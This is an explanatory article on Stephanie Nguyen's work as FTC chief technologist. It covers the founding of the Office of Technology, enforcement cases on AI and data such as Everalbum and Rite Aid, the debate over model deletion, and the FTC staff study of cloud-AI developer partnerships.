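# Stephanie T. Nguyen, the FTC's technologists and AI enforcement

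## How Nguyen built the FTC's Office of Technology, 2021–2023

From 2021 to 2025, Stephanie T. Nguyen was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. She served under Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, and founded the Office of Technology, a central team of engineers, data scientists, designers and researchers who help the agency's lawyers investigate companies. She is now a senior fellow at Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy.

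Nguyen's work matters to AI policy because it tested what an agency can do about AI with the law it already has, while much of the debate over regulation concerns laws that legislatures have yet to pass. The FTC can demand a company's documents, question it and bind it by order, whether the product is a heating pad or a chatbot. Nguyen thought the agency had too few people who could tell what the newer products did.

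### From designer to chief technologist

Before joining the FTC, Nguyen designed software and studied how people use it. At the US Digital Service, a White House unit that builds online services for other agencies, she worked on visa processing, access to Medicare and Medicaid, and student loans. She then did investigative research at the MIT Media Lab and at Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products. According to *Stephanie Nguyen*, her profile at Columbia's Center for Law and the Economy, she examined fees on food delivery apps during the pandemic, how mental health apps handled data, and car insurance prices that varied with a driver's education and occupation. The insurance work concerned what a company may charge people based on what it knows about them, a question she continued to work on at the FTC and afterwards.

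She became acting chief technologist in October 2021, when her predecessor, Erie Meyer, left for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as MeriTalk reported. Khan appointed her to the post outright on October 3, 2022, according to her FTC biography, and she took charge of the new office at its launch in February 2023. (FTC documents call her both "Chief Technologist" and "Chief Technology Officer"; the job is the same.)

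Nguyen had earlier efforts to build on. In Meyer's time the FTC was already advertising for technologists to work in small teams alongside its attorneys, Digiday reported, and Meyer was saying that the agency might need to look at "restructuring business incentives" where compliance on paper changed nothing. Khan had also set up an informal AI Strategy Group to work with the chief technologist. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Lina M. Khan Announces New Appointments in Agency Leadership Positions* lists its members as Olivier Sylvain, Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. Nguyen turned arrangements like these, which depended on who happened to be at the agency, into a standing office.

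### What the FTC can demand and order

Most of the FTC's work on AI rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if what a company says, leaves out or does is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a point is material if it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. If a company aims a claim mainly at one group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it. The definition doesn't require intent, so a company that sincerely believes an exaggerated claim about its software can still break the law.

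Unfairness is a separate test, and a company can fail it without lying. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection uses civil investigative demands (CIDs) to find out whether a company has crossed either line. A CID works like a subpoena, but it can require written answers to questions as well as documents and testimony. The company may petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and the Commission may ask a federal court to enforce it.

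The commissioners, not their staff, decide what happens next. If they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. The company can contest it before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the full Commission and then to a federal court. If the company settles instead, it signs a consent agreement, admitting no liability and giving up its right to judicial review. The commissioners open the proposed order to public comment, normally for thirty days, and then decide whether to make it final.

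The result is a consent order, a binding settlement that sets out what the company must do or stop doing. If the company violates a final order, a federal district court can assess a civil penalty for each violation, so the order's wording matters. If an order requires only that a company behave reasonably, the agency will have to argue later about what "reasonably" meant. A specific technical duty is far easier to check, but someone has to know enough about the system to write one.

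The FTC can also question companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. Section 6(b) of the same act lets it require a company to answer specific questions in writing about its organization, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. The agency uses this power for broad industry studies that have no particular enforcement purpose, and it may publish parts of what it learns when that serves the public interest. A company can petition to limit or quash a 6(b) order, as it can a CID. If it fails to comply, it receives a notice of default, and after a thirty-day grace period it is liable for a penalty for each further day.

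### The founding argument

Nguyen made her case for the office in *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, a February 2023 post on the agency's technology blog. She began with radio, which gave sellers a powerful new channel for false advertising as sets spread through American living rooms. Among companies of the period, Vit-O-Net claimed that the magnetic field of its heating pad could cure rheumatism, and Fairyfoot promised that its plaster would instantly dissolve bunion pain. In the 1930s the FTC responded with a Special Board of Investigation, which studied radio transcripts in bulk. When a complaint came in, staff asked the seller for copies of its advertisements and for product samples and formulas, then took scientific advice from the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service.

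The comparison shows that the FTC has policed new technology under general rules before, for the familiar wrongs of consumer injury, deception and damage to competition. It gives less support to Nguyen's case for a permanent team, because by her own account the agency managed in the 1930s by borrowing experts, the practice she wanted it to move beyond. That case has to rest on what had changed since, and Nguyen pointed to pace and volume. Companies in every sector now used AI and depended on personal data, more of the FTC's matters needed technical knowledge, and the agency could no longer "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts."

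Another reason is that algorithms are harder to inspect than the product in the radio story. Staff could send for a sample of a bunion plaster and ask the Public Health Service about it. An algorithm that sets prices or ranks job applicants sits on the company's own servers, and the company usually knows the most about how it works. In Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, Tejas Narechania of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology said that with its own experts, the FTC could stop relying for information "on the very entities it's supposed to be scrutinizing." Narechania added that critics had sometimes faulted the agency for not fully understanding the technology in the industries it oversees.

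Nguyen gave the office three tasks, which the FTC repeated in its launch announcement. She said the top priority was supporting investigations and lawsuits. The office would also advise the agency's staff and commissioners on policy and research, including 6(b) studies and briefings for Congress, and engage with outside researchers and the public through workshops, conferences and blog posts.

### What a technologist does in a case

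One of Nguyen's examples of the first task, from the founding post, was "dissecting claims made about an AI-powered product" to see whether the offering was snake oil. This is a question of deception, so the lawyers must establish what the company told its customers and whether it was true. Most of the evidence on the second point is inside the company.

The technologist's work starts with the civil investigative demand (CID). In an interview for Marketplace's *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023), Nguyen explained that her team drafted the technical requests in these demands, and gave the example of a company that sets prices by algorithm. The FTC might ask how the company develops and implements its pricing models, and then for the inputs, variables and parameters. For an AI product with a bold accuracy claim, the natural equivalents would be the tests behind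 the claim, the test data and the errors the company recorded. Imprecise requests can lead to vague answers, and a lawyer who does not know that such records normally exist may never ask for them. The technologists also help the attorneys understand the company's answers.

The other example was location data. Nguyen wrote that the FTC's technologists, lawyers and data scientists were trying to work out how companies gather and sell such data and what harm this might do to consumers. This work involves following the data from the app code that records a phone's position, through whoever buys the records, to what the buyers can infer about the phone's owner. In a September 2024 speech, *Breaking the Cycle*, Nguyen (2024) described a simple version of the problem from an older FTC complaint about a flashlight app. She said people expected such an app to switch on a light, not to send detailed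 data about their device to advertising networks. Tracing the data bears directly on the unfairness test, because people can hardly avoid an injury from a transfer they cannot see.

Technologists also help write remedies. In the founding post, Nguyen cited as models recent orders that required a company to adopt phishing-resistant login checks, or to publish and follow a schedule for deleting data. An outsider can verify whether a company has done either.

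### A small team

FTC officials told the Washington Post that the office would add roughly a dozen technologists to the agency's existing ten, according to Slashdot's *FTC Launches New Office to Investigate Tech Companies, Seeks Tech Researchers*. Sixteen months later, Nguyen (2024) said in *The Great Doing*, a keynote to an academic conference on algorithmic fairness, that her team numbered "about a dozen."

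The two figures count different things. The plan would have brought the number of technologists across the whole agency to about 22, while the 2024 figure covered only Nguyen's office, and some specialists had long worked in the FTC's bureaus. The office may well have filled its planned posts, but we can't tell from these figures. The FTC used the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in fiscal 2024, so Nguyen's team made up about one percent of the agency. For the following year, the FTC asked for money to enlarge the office and rely less on outside consultants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Office of Technology*, but the agency's appropriation stayed at $425.7 million.

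Nguyen hired people from a range of backgrounds. The examples she gave in 2024 included a software engineer and journalist who had built a version of the Tor privacy browser for the iPhone, a data journalist who had covered algorithmic discrimination, a mathematician who studied digital advertising, and a civic technologist who had streamlined income checks for food stamps. She looked for more than technical skill, and had told Marketplace that she wanted people who could spot the key facts in dense documents, explain them to non-specialists and think about a company's business incentives.

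By March 2024, Nguyen's staff were presenting the office as a model for others. In a report on building technical capacity, they wrote that governments needed technologists "not just to build and design technology products and services" but to support policy and law enforcement (quoted in Nextgov's *Help wanted*, 2024). They also provided a sample job description for other agencies to copy. On the same day, 24 competition authorities, including the FTC and the US Justice Department, signed a joint statement in favor of more technical expertise.

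### Would it change anything?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Building Technical Expertise in the Federal Trade Commission* argued for placing new technologists inside the bureaus of Consumer Protection, Competition and Economics, close to the cases, rather than in a central office. It said that chief technologists in the chair's office had in the past highlighted broad industry issues more than they had helped with particular matters. Nguyen's design partly addressed this objection. Her team was central, but she set up fixed points of contact where it and the two enforcement bureaus sorted through casework together, and the bureaus kept their own specialists. Central placement also had an advantage for AI, where the same large collection of data can raise a privacy problem for one bureau and a competition problem for another.

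A more basic doubt is whether such an office could change much, wherever it sat. The doubt is well founded on legal power, because the commissioners approved the office by four votes to none but gave it no authority of its own. Its technologists cannot open a case, issue a complaint or accept a settlement, and their role in the launch announcement is to support, assist and advise. The FTC also didn't need the office to write inventive remedies. In May 2021, before Nguyen became acting chief, it finalized an order that made the photo app company Everalbum destroy models and algorithms built from users' photos. The orders she cited as examples in the founding post also came before the launch.

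But an adviser who drafts the questions, reads the answers and helps write the order can affect a case without having a vote. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often this happened, because FTC investigations are generally confidential until there is a complaint. In her farewell post on the FTC's blog in January 2025, Nguyen credited the period's achievements to staff across the agency, without claiming them for her team.

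The 6(b) studies are better evidence that the office mattered. They consist almost entirely of technical and commercial questions, and someone has to frame them. According to her Columbia profile, Nguyen led two of the studies, on investments in generative AI and on the use of personal data to set prices, though the commissioners still had to issue the orders. The office has so little formal power that it depends on a chair and bureau directors who want its help, as Khan plainly did. It has outlasted Nguyen's and Khan's time at the agency, with Ian Mason later serving as its acting head, but its existence does not oblige anyone to consult it.

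## Nguyen's case for acting on business models and data, 2023–2024

In June 2024, Nguyen gave the keynote *The Great Doing* in Rio de Janeiro at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The talk was about present harms. Speaking for herself and not the Commission, she argued that regulators had relied too much on getting companies to disclose what they do with people's data. She said regulators should look at how a company makes money and write remedies that target that business model.

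### Why disclosure leaves incentives alone

Nguyen began with transparency, a value included in the name of her audience's conference. Disclosure can show outsiders what a company is doing, but by itself it gives the company no reason to stop. She compared it to stripping fresh paint off a ship, which reveals that the hull is corroding but doesn't keep the ship from sinking.

Her main example was notice and choice, the approach to privacy that relies on companies disclosing their practices and users agreeing to them. Nguyen had spent years designing the screens where users see these disclosures and agree to them, and she called the approach broken. It leaves users to work through the complexity, though they know far less than the company about where their data will go. She also argued that notice and choice had backfired and "emboldened corporations to recklessly amass consumer data."

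Her evidence supports the first claim better than the second. She cited research finding that thousands of EU websites may disregard people's consent choices, claiming a legitimate business interest in the data. If so, companies get around consent even where privacy law is stricter than US federal law. But the research doesn't show whether they would have collected less data under another system.

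Nguyen said that personal data is often a technology company's main source of economic power, so the company designs its advertisements and sign-up screens to collect more of it. A large store of data can also keep competitors out. A clearer privacy policy doesn't make collecting the data less profitable, so she wanted enforcers to scrutinize how business models create incentives, a principle she credited to Khan. She also applied it to chips, cloud computing and open-weight models, but her most detailed examples concerned personal data.

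### Pixels and data brokers

A tracking pixel is a small piece of code, often an invisible image, that a website's owner places on a page. When the page loads, the visitor's browser sends details of the visit to an outside company, such as an advertising platform. If the page is about a particular medicine, those details may reveal something about the visitor's health.

The Commission alleged that GoodRx, a telehealth and prescription drug provider, disclosed users' health information to Facebook, Google and others without telling the users. It made a similar allegation against BetterHelp, an online counseling service, which agreed to pay $7.8 million, according to The Record's *FTC's Khan warns tech industry that agency will strictly enforce AI data*. Both complaints involved pixels. FTC staff wrote that consumers cannot avoid invisible pixels and that attempts to strip out personal information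 may not work.

Hashing turns an email address into a string of characters that looks meaningless, but a platform can hash its own users' addresses the same way and look for matches. Nguyen quoted Ed Felten, an earlier FTC chief technologist, who in 2012 called hashing "vastly overrated" as a way to make data anonymous.

Data brokers are even further removed from the people whose data they sell. The Commission alleged that X-Mode Social collected precise locations from people's phones, through its own apps and third parties, without informed consent. InMarket sorted consumers into nearly 2,000 audience segments, including "parents of preschoolers," "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy." Such labels reveal more than a list of coordinates and are easier to sell to advertisers.

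The January 2024 settlements barred X-Mode from selling sensitive location data, and InMarket from offering any product that categorizes or targets people based on it. The InMarket order shows what Nguyen meant by going "upstream," because it took away part of the business that made the data worth collecting. A better consent screen would have left those products on sale.

### Everalbum: from a broken promise to model deletion

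Everalbum's app, Ever, stored and organized people's photos. In February 2017 the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and turned facial recognition on by default, according to the FTC's complaint. Between July 2018 and April 2019 it told users that it would not apply the technology unless they turned it on. Users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union did have that choice, but the complaint alleged that facial recognition was on for everyone else and that they could not turn it off.

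Everalbum also allegedly combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to develop its own facial recognition technology. It used some of that technology in services it sold to business customers, though it did not give them the photos. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

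The FTC's settlement with Everalbum required the company to delete the photos and videos of departed users, the "face embeddings" (numerical descriptions of facial features) of users who had not expressly consented, and any facial recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos. The last requirement is called model deletion or, among lawyers, algorithmic disgorgement. The settlement included it because a trained model still works after its training data is deleted, so Everalbum could otherwise have deleted the photos and kept the models.

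Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, reasoned that the agency already made companies give up money they had earned by deception and that the same principle should apply to algorithms (quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021). Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the order a "course correction." Earlier settlements, including one with Google and YouTube, had not made companies forfeit such technology, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the settlement in January 2021, nine months before Nguyen became acting chief technologist.

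### Rite Aid: errors, a ban and testing duties

The FTC alleged that Everalbum had wrongly used people's photos to build a system. Its case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, was mainly about how the company used systems that vendors had supplied.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. Employees added images to a watchlist, many of them poor-quality stills from security cameras or phones, and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. When the system found a supposed match, it alerted employees. For most people on the list, employees were instructed to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

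FTC staff described some of the alleged errors in a blog post. In one five-day period, Rite Aid's system generated over 900 alerts for a single image, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. An image uploaded in the Bronx set off over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. False matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. Rite Aid allegedly never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system for accuracy, although the vendor had expressly disclaimed responsibility for misidentifications.

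Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. Alder reported in the HIPAA Journal that the company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot before the FTC began investigating. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided which account was right.

In December 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 to file the case and the proposed settlement. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and direct third parties to do the same.

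If Rite Aid adopted another automated biometric system for security, or returned to facial recognition after the ban, it would need solid proof that the system was accurate before using it. It would then have to keep testing the system, control the quality of the images and train its staff. If it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm, it would have to shut the system down. These duties closely follow the alleged failures, and they are specific enough for an outsider to check, as Nguyen thought remedies should be. It isn't clear how much her office contributed. The FTC's announcement named five principal attorneys, all from the Bureau of Consumer Protection, and did not mention the technologists.

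The duties were never fully tested. Rite Aid had closed all its stores by October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025).

### What each remedy reaches

Nguyen grouped these orders together, but they work differently. Deleting data removes the records but leaves anything the company has already built from them. Deleting a model removes the product as well, though the company may train a replacement on data it obtains lawfully. A ban on a use applies however good the data or the model is. The Rite Aid order needed such a ban because the company could otherwise have deleted its watchlist, bought another system and started again. A 2023 order on Amazon's Alexa combined two approaches by requiring Amazon to delete inactive users' data and barring it from using unlawfully kept location data and children's voice recordings to train or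 improve its algorithms.

Nguyen counted nearly a dozen actions since Everalbum that required companies to delete algorithms. The FTC used model deletion far more often during her tenure than before it, but the remedy is older than her office. Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces it in *The Deletion Remedy* to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. Everalbum followed in 2021, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, in March 2022, when Nguyen was acting chief technologist but before her office opened. The GoodRx action came in February 2023, the month the office opened. The orders against BetterHelp, Amazon, Rite Aid, X-Mode and InMarket came later.

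### Quiet changes to terms, and cloned voices

A company that wants training data for AI may already hold plenty, collected under promises that don't allow that use. It may be tempted to change those promises. In *AI (and other) Companies*, a February 2024 post on its technology blog, the FTC warned that this could be unfair or deceptive if users learned of the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms of service or privacy policy. Nguyen repeated the warning almost word for word in her keynote.

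The legal theory predates generative AI. Two decades earlier, the FTC charged Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy without notice or consent so that it could share customers' data, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). Contract law offers users less protection. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, points out in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that some terms of use commit people in advance to unspecified future changes.

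Later that month, Khan said that companies must "actively notify users" of such a change, but also that sensitive health, location and browsing data was "simply off limits for model training," according to The Record. A company could meet the first requirement with a proper notice, but no notice would allow it to train on the sensitive data. Nguyen called her own passage on the subject "back to basics with notice and choice," which suggests that she wanted less reliance on disclosure, but not an end to it.

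She saw voice cloning, the use of software to imitate a particular person's speech, as a new way to commit familiar kinds of fraud. Scammers still want anonymity and money, and a convincing voice helps them extort money. People who earn a living with their voices can also lose income when others copy those voices. In November 2023 the FTC announced a Voice Cloning Challenge to encourage ways of preventing these harms. The challenge built on the agency's contest against robocalls ten years earlier, which had spurred work on call blocking.

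Nguyen said the FTC could also use the FTC Act, the Telemarketing Sales Rule and its new rule on impersonation. Existing law did not cover everything, though, and the agency had proposed a further rule against impersonating individuals, which it still listed as a proposal in January 2025 (FTC, 2025). Her focus on business models is also less useful against anonymous callers, whom the FTC must first find, than against a company like InMarket, whose business an order could change.

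### Does consent respect people's choices?

In a September 2025 speech, Christopher Mufarrige, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, argued for keeping notice and choice. Speaking for himself, he said that people differ in how much privacy they want, and that the same person may want more or less at different times (Mufarrige, 2025, *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*). Someone looking for a new job, for example, keeps the search secret, then announces the result to everyone. A government rule about what data companies may use cannot easily adjust to such preferences.

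Ignorance also doesn't prove that a choice was bad. Mufarrige doesn't know exactly how his car's suspension works, and knowing wouldn't have changed his decision to buy the car. The important question is whether a company hid something that would have changed the customer's decision.

In *After Notice and Choice*, a 2025 law review article, Khan, Levine and Nguyen answered the general case for consent by arguing that companies had overwhelmed people with dense notices while collecting vast amounts of data. They wanted the FTC to use its power over unfair practices to set substantive limits. Lemley agrees that consent has failed and thinks they should go further, because courts now enforce terms that people have neither seen nor really accepted. He cites a study in which only 0.2% of consumers looked at a software license for more than a second. Because so few people read the terms, a click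 is poor evidence of what they want, though they might not object to the terms if they did read them.

The two sides are closer on hidden practices than their language suggests. Mufarrige shares the concern about vague or hidden notices and promised to investigate them. His own test gives good grounds for a case like GoodRx, because many people would surely care that a prescription service was telling Facebook about their health. The two sides disagree mainly about practices that a company discloses clearly and users accept. Mufarrige holds that these cause no privacy harm if the company keeps to the terms, while Khan and her co-authors would still limit some uses.

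Mufarrige also argued that the article recast settlements about notice and choice as "substantive" protections. He has a point about Everalbum, because the complaint depended on what the company had told its users, and the order lets the company use their biometric data again with express consent. The criticism applies less well to the InMarket order, which banned a kind of product.

### Costs, benefits and the FTC's authority

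Mufarrige also complained that the FTC under Khan had often cut short the weighing of harms and benefits in the unfairness test. He argued that free online services depend on data, and cited an estimate that ten digital services are worth $1.29 trillion a year to American consumers. That figure measures the total value of the services, not how much of it a particular limit on data would remove. In his notes, he cited studies that found large gains from targeted advertising, but also one that found it raised revenue by only 4% over advertising matched to the page.

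Rite Aid is a fairly strong case for a ban even under his test. Employees allegedly searched and publicly accused innocent people, who couldn't avoid a system the company kept secret. The ban covered one company for five years. But the FTC's public summaries give no estimate of how much theft the system prevented, so readers cannot check whether the harm outweighed the benefit.

TechFreedom, a think tank, raised a separate objection in *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), its comments on a privacy rule that the FTC was considering. It accepted that notice and choice had proved inadequate but argued that only Congress could replace it. This is a serious argument against a general rule, but it has less force against individual orders, where the FTC alleges a particular injury under a law that Congress has already passed. Still, a long series of settlements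 can come to work like a rule without any court having approved it, and Mufarrige accused the agency of legislating in this way.

### Is model deletion fair, and can anyone check it?

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, supports model deletion in some cases but objects to the wording of the FTC's orders, which cover models that originated "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule because a tiny share of unlawful data could require deleting an entire model, even if that share added nothing to the model's value and caused no harm. Ordinary disgorgement is narrower because it requires a causal link to the wrongdoing and a penalty proportional to the gain.

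Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's uses of the remedy so far have been plausibly proportionate, and the Everalbum case fits that judgment. The company allegedly misled the people whose faces it used to build the product it had to delete. A large language model that contained a few unlawfully obtained records would be a much harder case. He wants courts and agencies to consider how culpable the company was, how much each side and the public stand to lose, and whether a narrower remedy would work. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy.

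In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee argues that enforcers first required the deletion of models built from unlawfully collected data, but now also invoke this remedy when the harm comes from how someone uses a model, even though deletion is often inappropriate in those cases. The Rite Aid order partly avoids this problem because its ban and testing duties deal with use directly.

Deletion of a model is difficult to verify in every case. A company can copy a model's files, and parts of the model may survive in later ones. An agency that sees one copy destroyed can't be sure there are no others. It can demand training records and threaten civil penalties, and its technologists can look for gaps in the company's account, but it still depends heavily on what the company has kept and chooses to reveal.

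A fairer rule could make investigators' work harder. Under the FTC's wording, they need only establish that unlawful data went into a model. To apply Wilf-Townsend's factors, they would also have to estimate how much the data contributed. Before accepting a narrower technical fix, they would need to test whether the company had removed the data's influence. Khan had said she wanted "easily administrable remedies with bright-line rules," and model deletion fits that description. Its simplicity helps a small team of technologists, but deletion becomes harder to justify as models grow larger and the unlawful share of their data shrinks.

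## AI companies under FTC scrutiny, 2023–2026

A company building an AI product needs chips, computing power, data and a model, which are the layers of the tech stack. It usually buys or rents some of them from much larger companies. In her 2024 keynote in Rio, Nguyen said enforcers should look beneath the product a customer sees. She took the idea from Khan, who wanted to find out which company was "driving or enabling the lawbreaking," even if it never dealt with the public.

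### Chips and cloud computing

On January 25, 2024, Nguyen opened her office's online summit on AI. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, used ChatGPT as an example to explain the AI stack (FTC, 2024). The application depends on a model, the model runs in a cloud provider's data centers, and the data centers depend on specialized chips. Sitaraman said fewer companies compete at each step down. Several offered models, but three dominated cloud computing, one led in designing the most advanced chips, and one led in manufacturing them. Only one made the photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A company with few or no competitors can raise its prices or favor its own products over those of its customers.

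Dave Rauchwerk, who had founded a chip company, said that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were making their own chips, so a chip startup's most obvious customers were also its competitors. He counted about 5,000 venture capitalists investing in AI startups, but only 300 in chip startups.

In Rio, Nguyen repeated Rauchwerk's account and added the case of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The FTC sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many other companies license, and the two companies dropped the deal. Nguyen pointed out that both had prospered since. Their success shows that companies can do well after a merger is blocked. It doesn't show that the market for AI chips became more competitive, and Nvidia kept its lead.

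The FTC had asked for public comments on cloud computing in March 2023, and Nguyen picked out three complaints. Some software licenses limited customers' use of the software on a rival's cloud. Some providers charged "egress fees" for moving data out, though moving it in was easier. Others required customers to spend a minimum amount, which can keep them from using a better service elsewhere because money spent with a rival doesn't count toward the minimum. The comments don't show how common these practices were.

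### Open-weight models

A startup can avoid the cost of training a model by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The saving may be large. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each.

Nguyen thought open-weight models could be "a positive force for innovation and competition," because companies can adapt them to their own needs. Their effect on competition depends largely on the license. If it bars large companies from commercial use, for example, the model puts less pressure on its rivals. Startups also still need chips to run the models, so open weights do little to reduce concentration lower in the stack.

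Nguyen was just as clear that criminals can adapt the same models for spam, scams and disinformation, or to make sexual images of people without their consent. She said FTC staff were watching both these harms and the gain in competition, but didn't say how the agency should weigh them. The question is awkward for the FTC because it works mainly through orders against companies. It can order a developer to delete a model, but the developer cannot recall copies others have downloaded.

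### The AI partnerships study

At the summit, Khan announced a new 6(b) study. The commissioners had sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about three partnerships, each between a cloud provider and an AI developer. The commissioners asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, information about their effect on product releases and governance, and the companies' own analyses of competition.

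The companies supplied information until September 2024. Nguyen's staff published their findings in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. They took the sums below from press reports and company statements.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
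|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic's reported commitment to Google was larger than Google's reported investment in Anthropic.

### How investment returns as cloud revenue

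FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for investments that return to the investor as cloud revenue. In its first round, Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic and received a stake in the company. A September 2023 contract reportedly required Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon would thus receive an amount equal to its investment as cloud revenue and keep its stake.

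The stake still costs Amazon money, because it has to supply the computing. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar of cloud service costs the provider 60 cents to deliver. Amazon would invest $4 billion, take in $4 billion and spend $2.4 billion providing the service, so its $4 billion stake would cost it $2.4 billion. More generally, the net cost is the investment minus the provider's profit on the committed spending.

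The investor also has some protection if the developer fails. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity it had built for its partner or use it itself. FTC staff withheld the company's name, as they did throughout the report, to protect confidential information.

A developer of large models would have to buy a great deal of computing anyway, so the commitment matters mainly because it determines in advance which company the developer will buy from. At least one cloud company had said publicly that it kept its investment decisions separate from its cloud contracts, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

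### What else the partners gained

The cloud companies also received a share of their partners' revenue and varying degrees of influence over the partners' decisions. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. At least one agreement gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Another effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model to its own customers before the model was available on the investor's cloud.

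Some investors also gained access to their partner's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One also received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, even though all three cloud companies were developing their own models.

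The developers gained scarce computing power, often at a discount, as well as technical help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Some of the discounts were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, but staff could not tell whether they were better than those other large customers negotiated privately.

### Would the deals harm competition?

Staff thought the partnerships might make it harder for other developers to get computing power. They had some evidence for this. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. But staff did not know whether the shortage had lasted, and demand for AI computing was high everywhere at the time.

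They also thought developers might find it hard to leave. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Amazon's, or vice versa, so a developer that changes chips must rewrite part of its code. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. But Anthropic had deals with both Amazon and Google, so a commitment to one cloud company doesn't always exclude its rivals.

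Their third worry was that investors could use a partner's confidential information to compete with it. There is good evidence that investors received such information, but staff wrote that whether this harmed competition was beyond the scope of the report. By the time the FTC report came out, the UK's competition authority had opened and closed inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships.

Khan was less cautious than the staff. In the FTC announcement, she said such partnerships can tie developers to one provider, leave startups short of what they need to build AI, and expose confidential information in ways that hurt competition.

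Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, voted to publish the report but objected to its chapter on possible effects. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the chapter or treat it with "tremendous skepticism." He had good reason to be cautious about the conclusions, but the chapter also contained evidence from the companies' own files, including the message about startups.

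Ferguson nonetheless wrote that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the largest technology companies, and that the FTC should stop them from blunting it by controlling AI developers. The other Republican, Holyoak, joined his objection but saw value in the new detail in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025). She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether such agreements contain terms that restrict free speech.

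The study led to no finding of illegality. Seven months later, lawyers were still unsure of its significance, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

### Operation AI Comply

During the study, the FTC was also suing companies over what they sold. On September 25, 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Khan repeated a line from the summit, that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books," as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

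Three of the companies, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, sold business opportunities. The FTC alleged that FBA Machine falsely promised guaranteed income from online stores that used AI. In each case, the FTC persuaded a federal court to temporarily halt the alleged conduct, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Moves to Expand AI Deployment Oversight with Operation AI Comply* (2024). The fourth company, DoNotPay, settled charges that it deceived customers about what its AI legal service could do.

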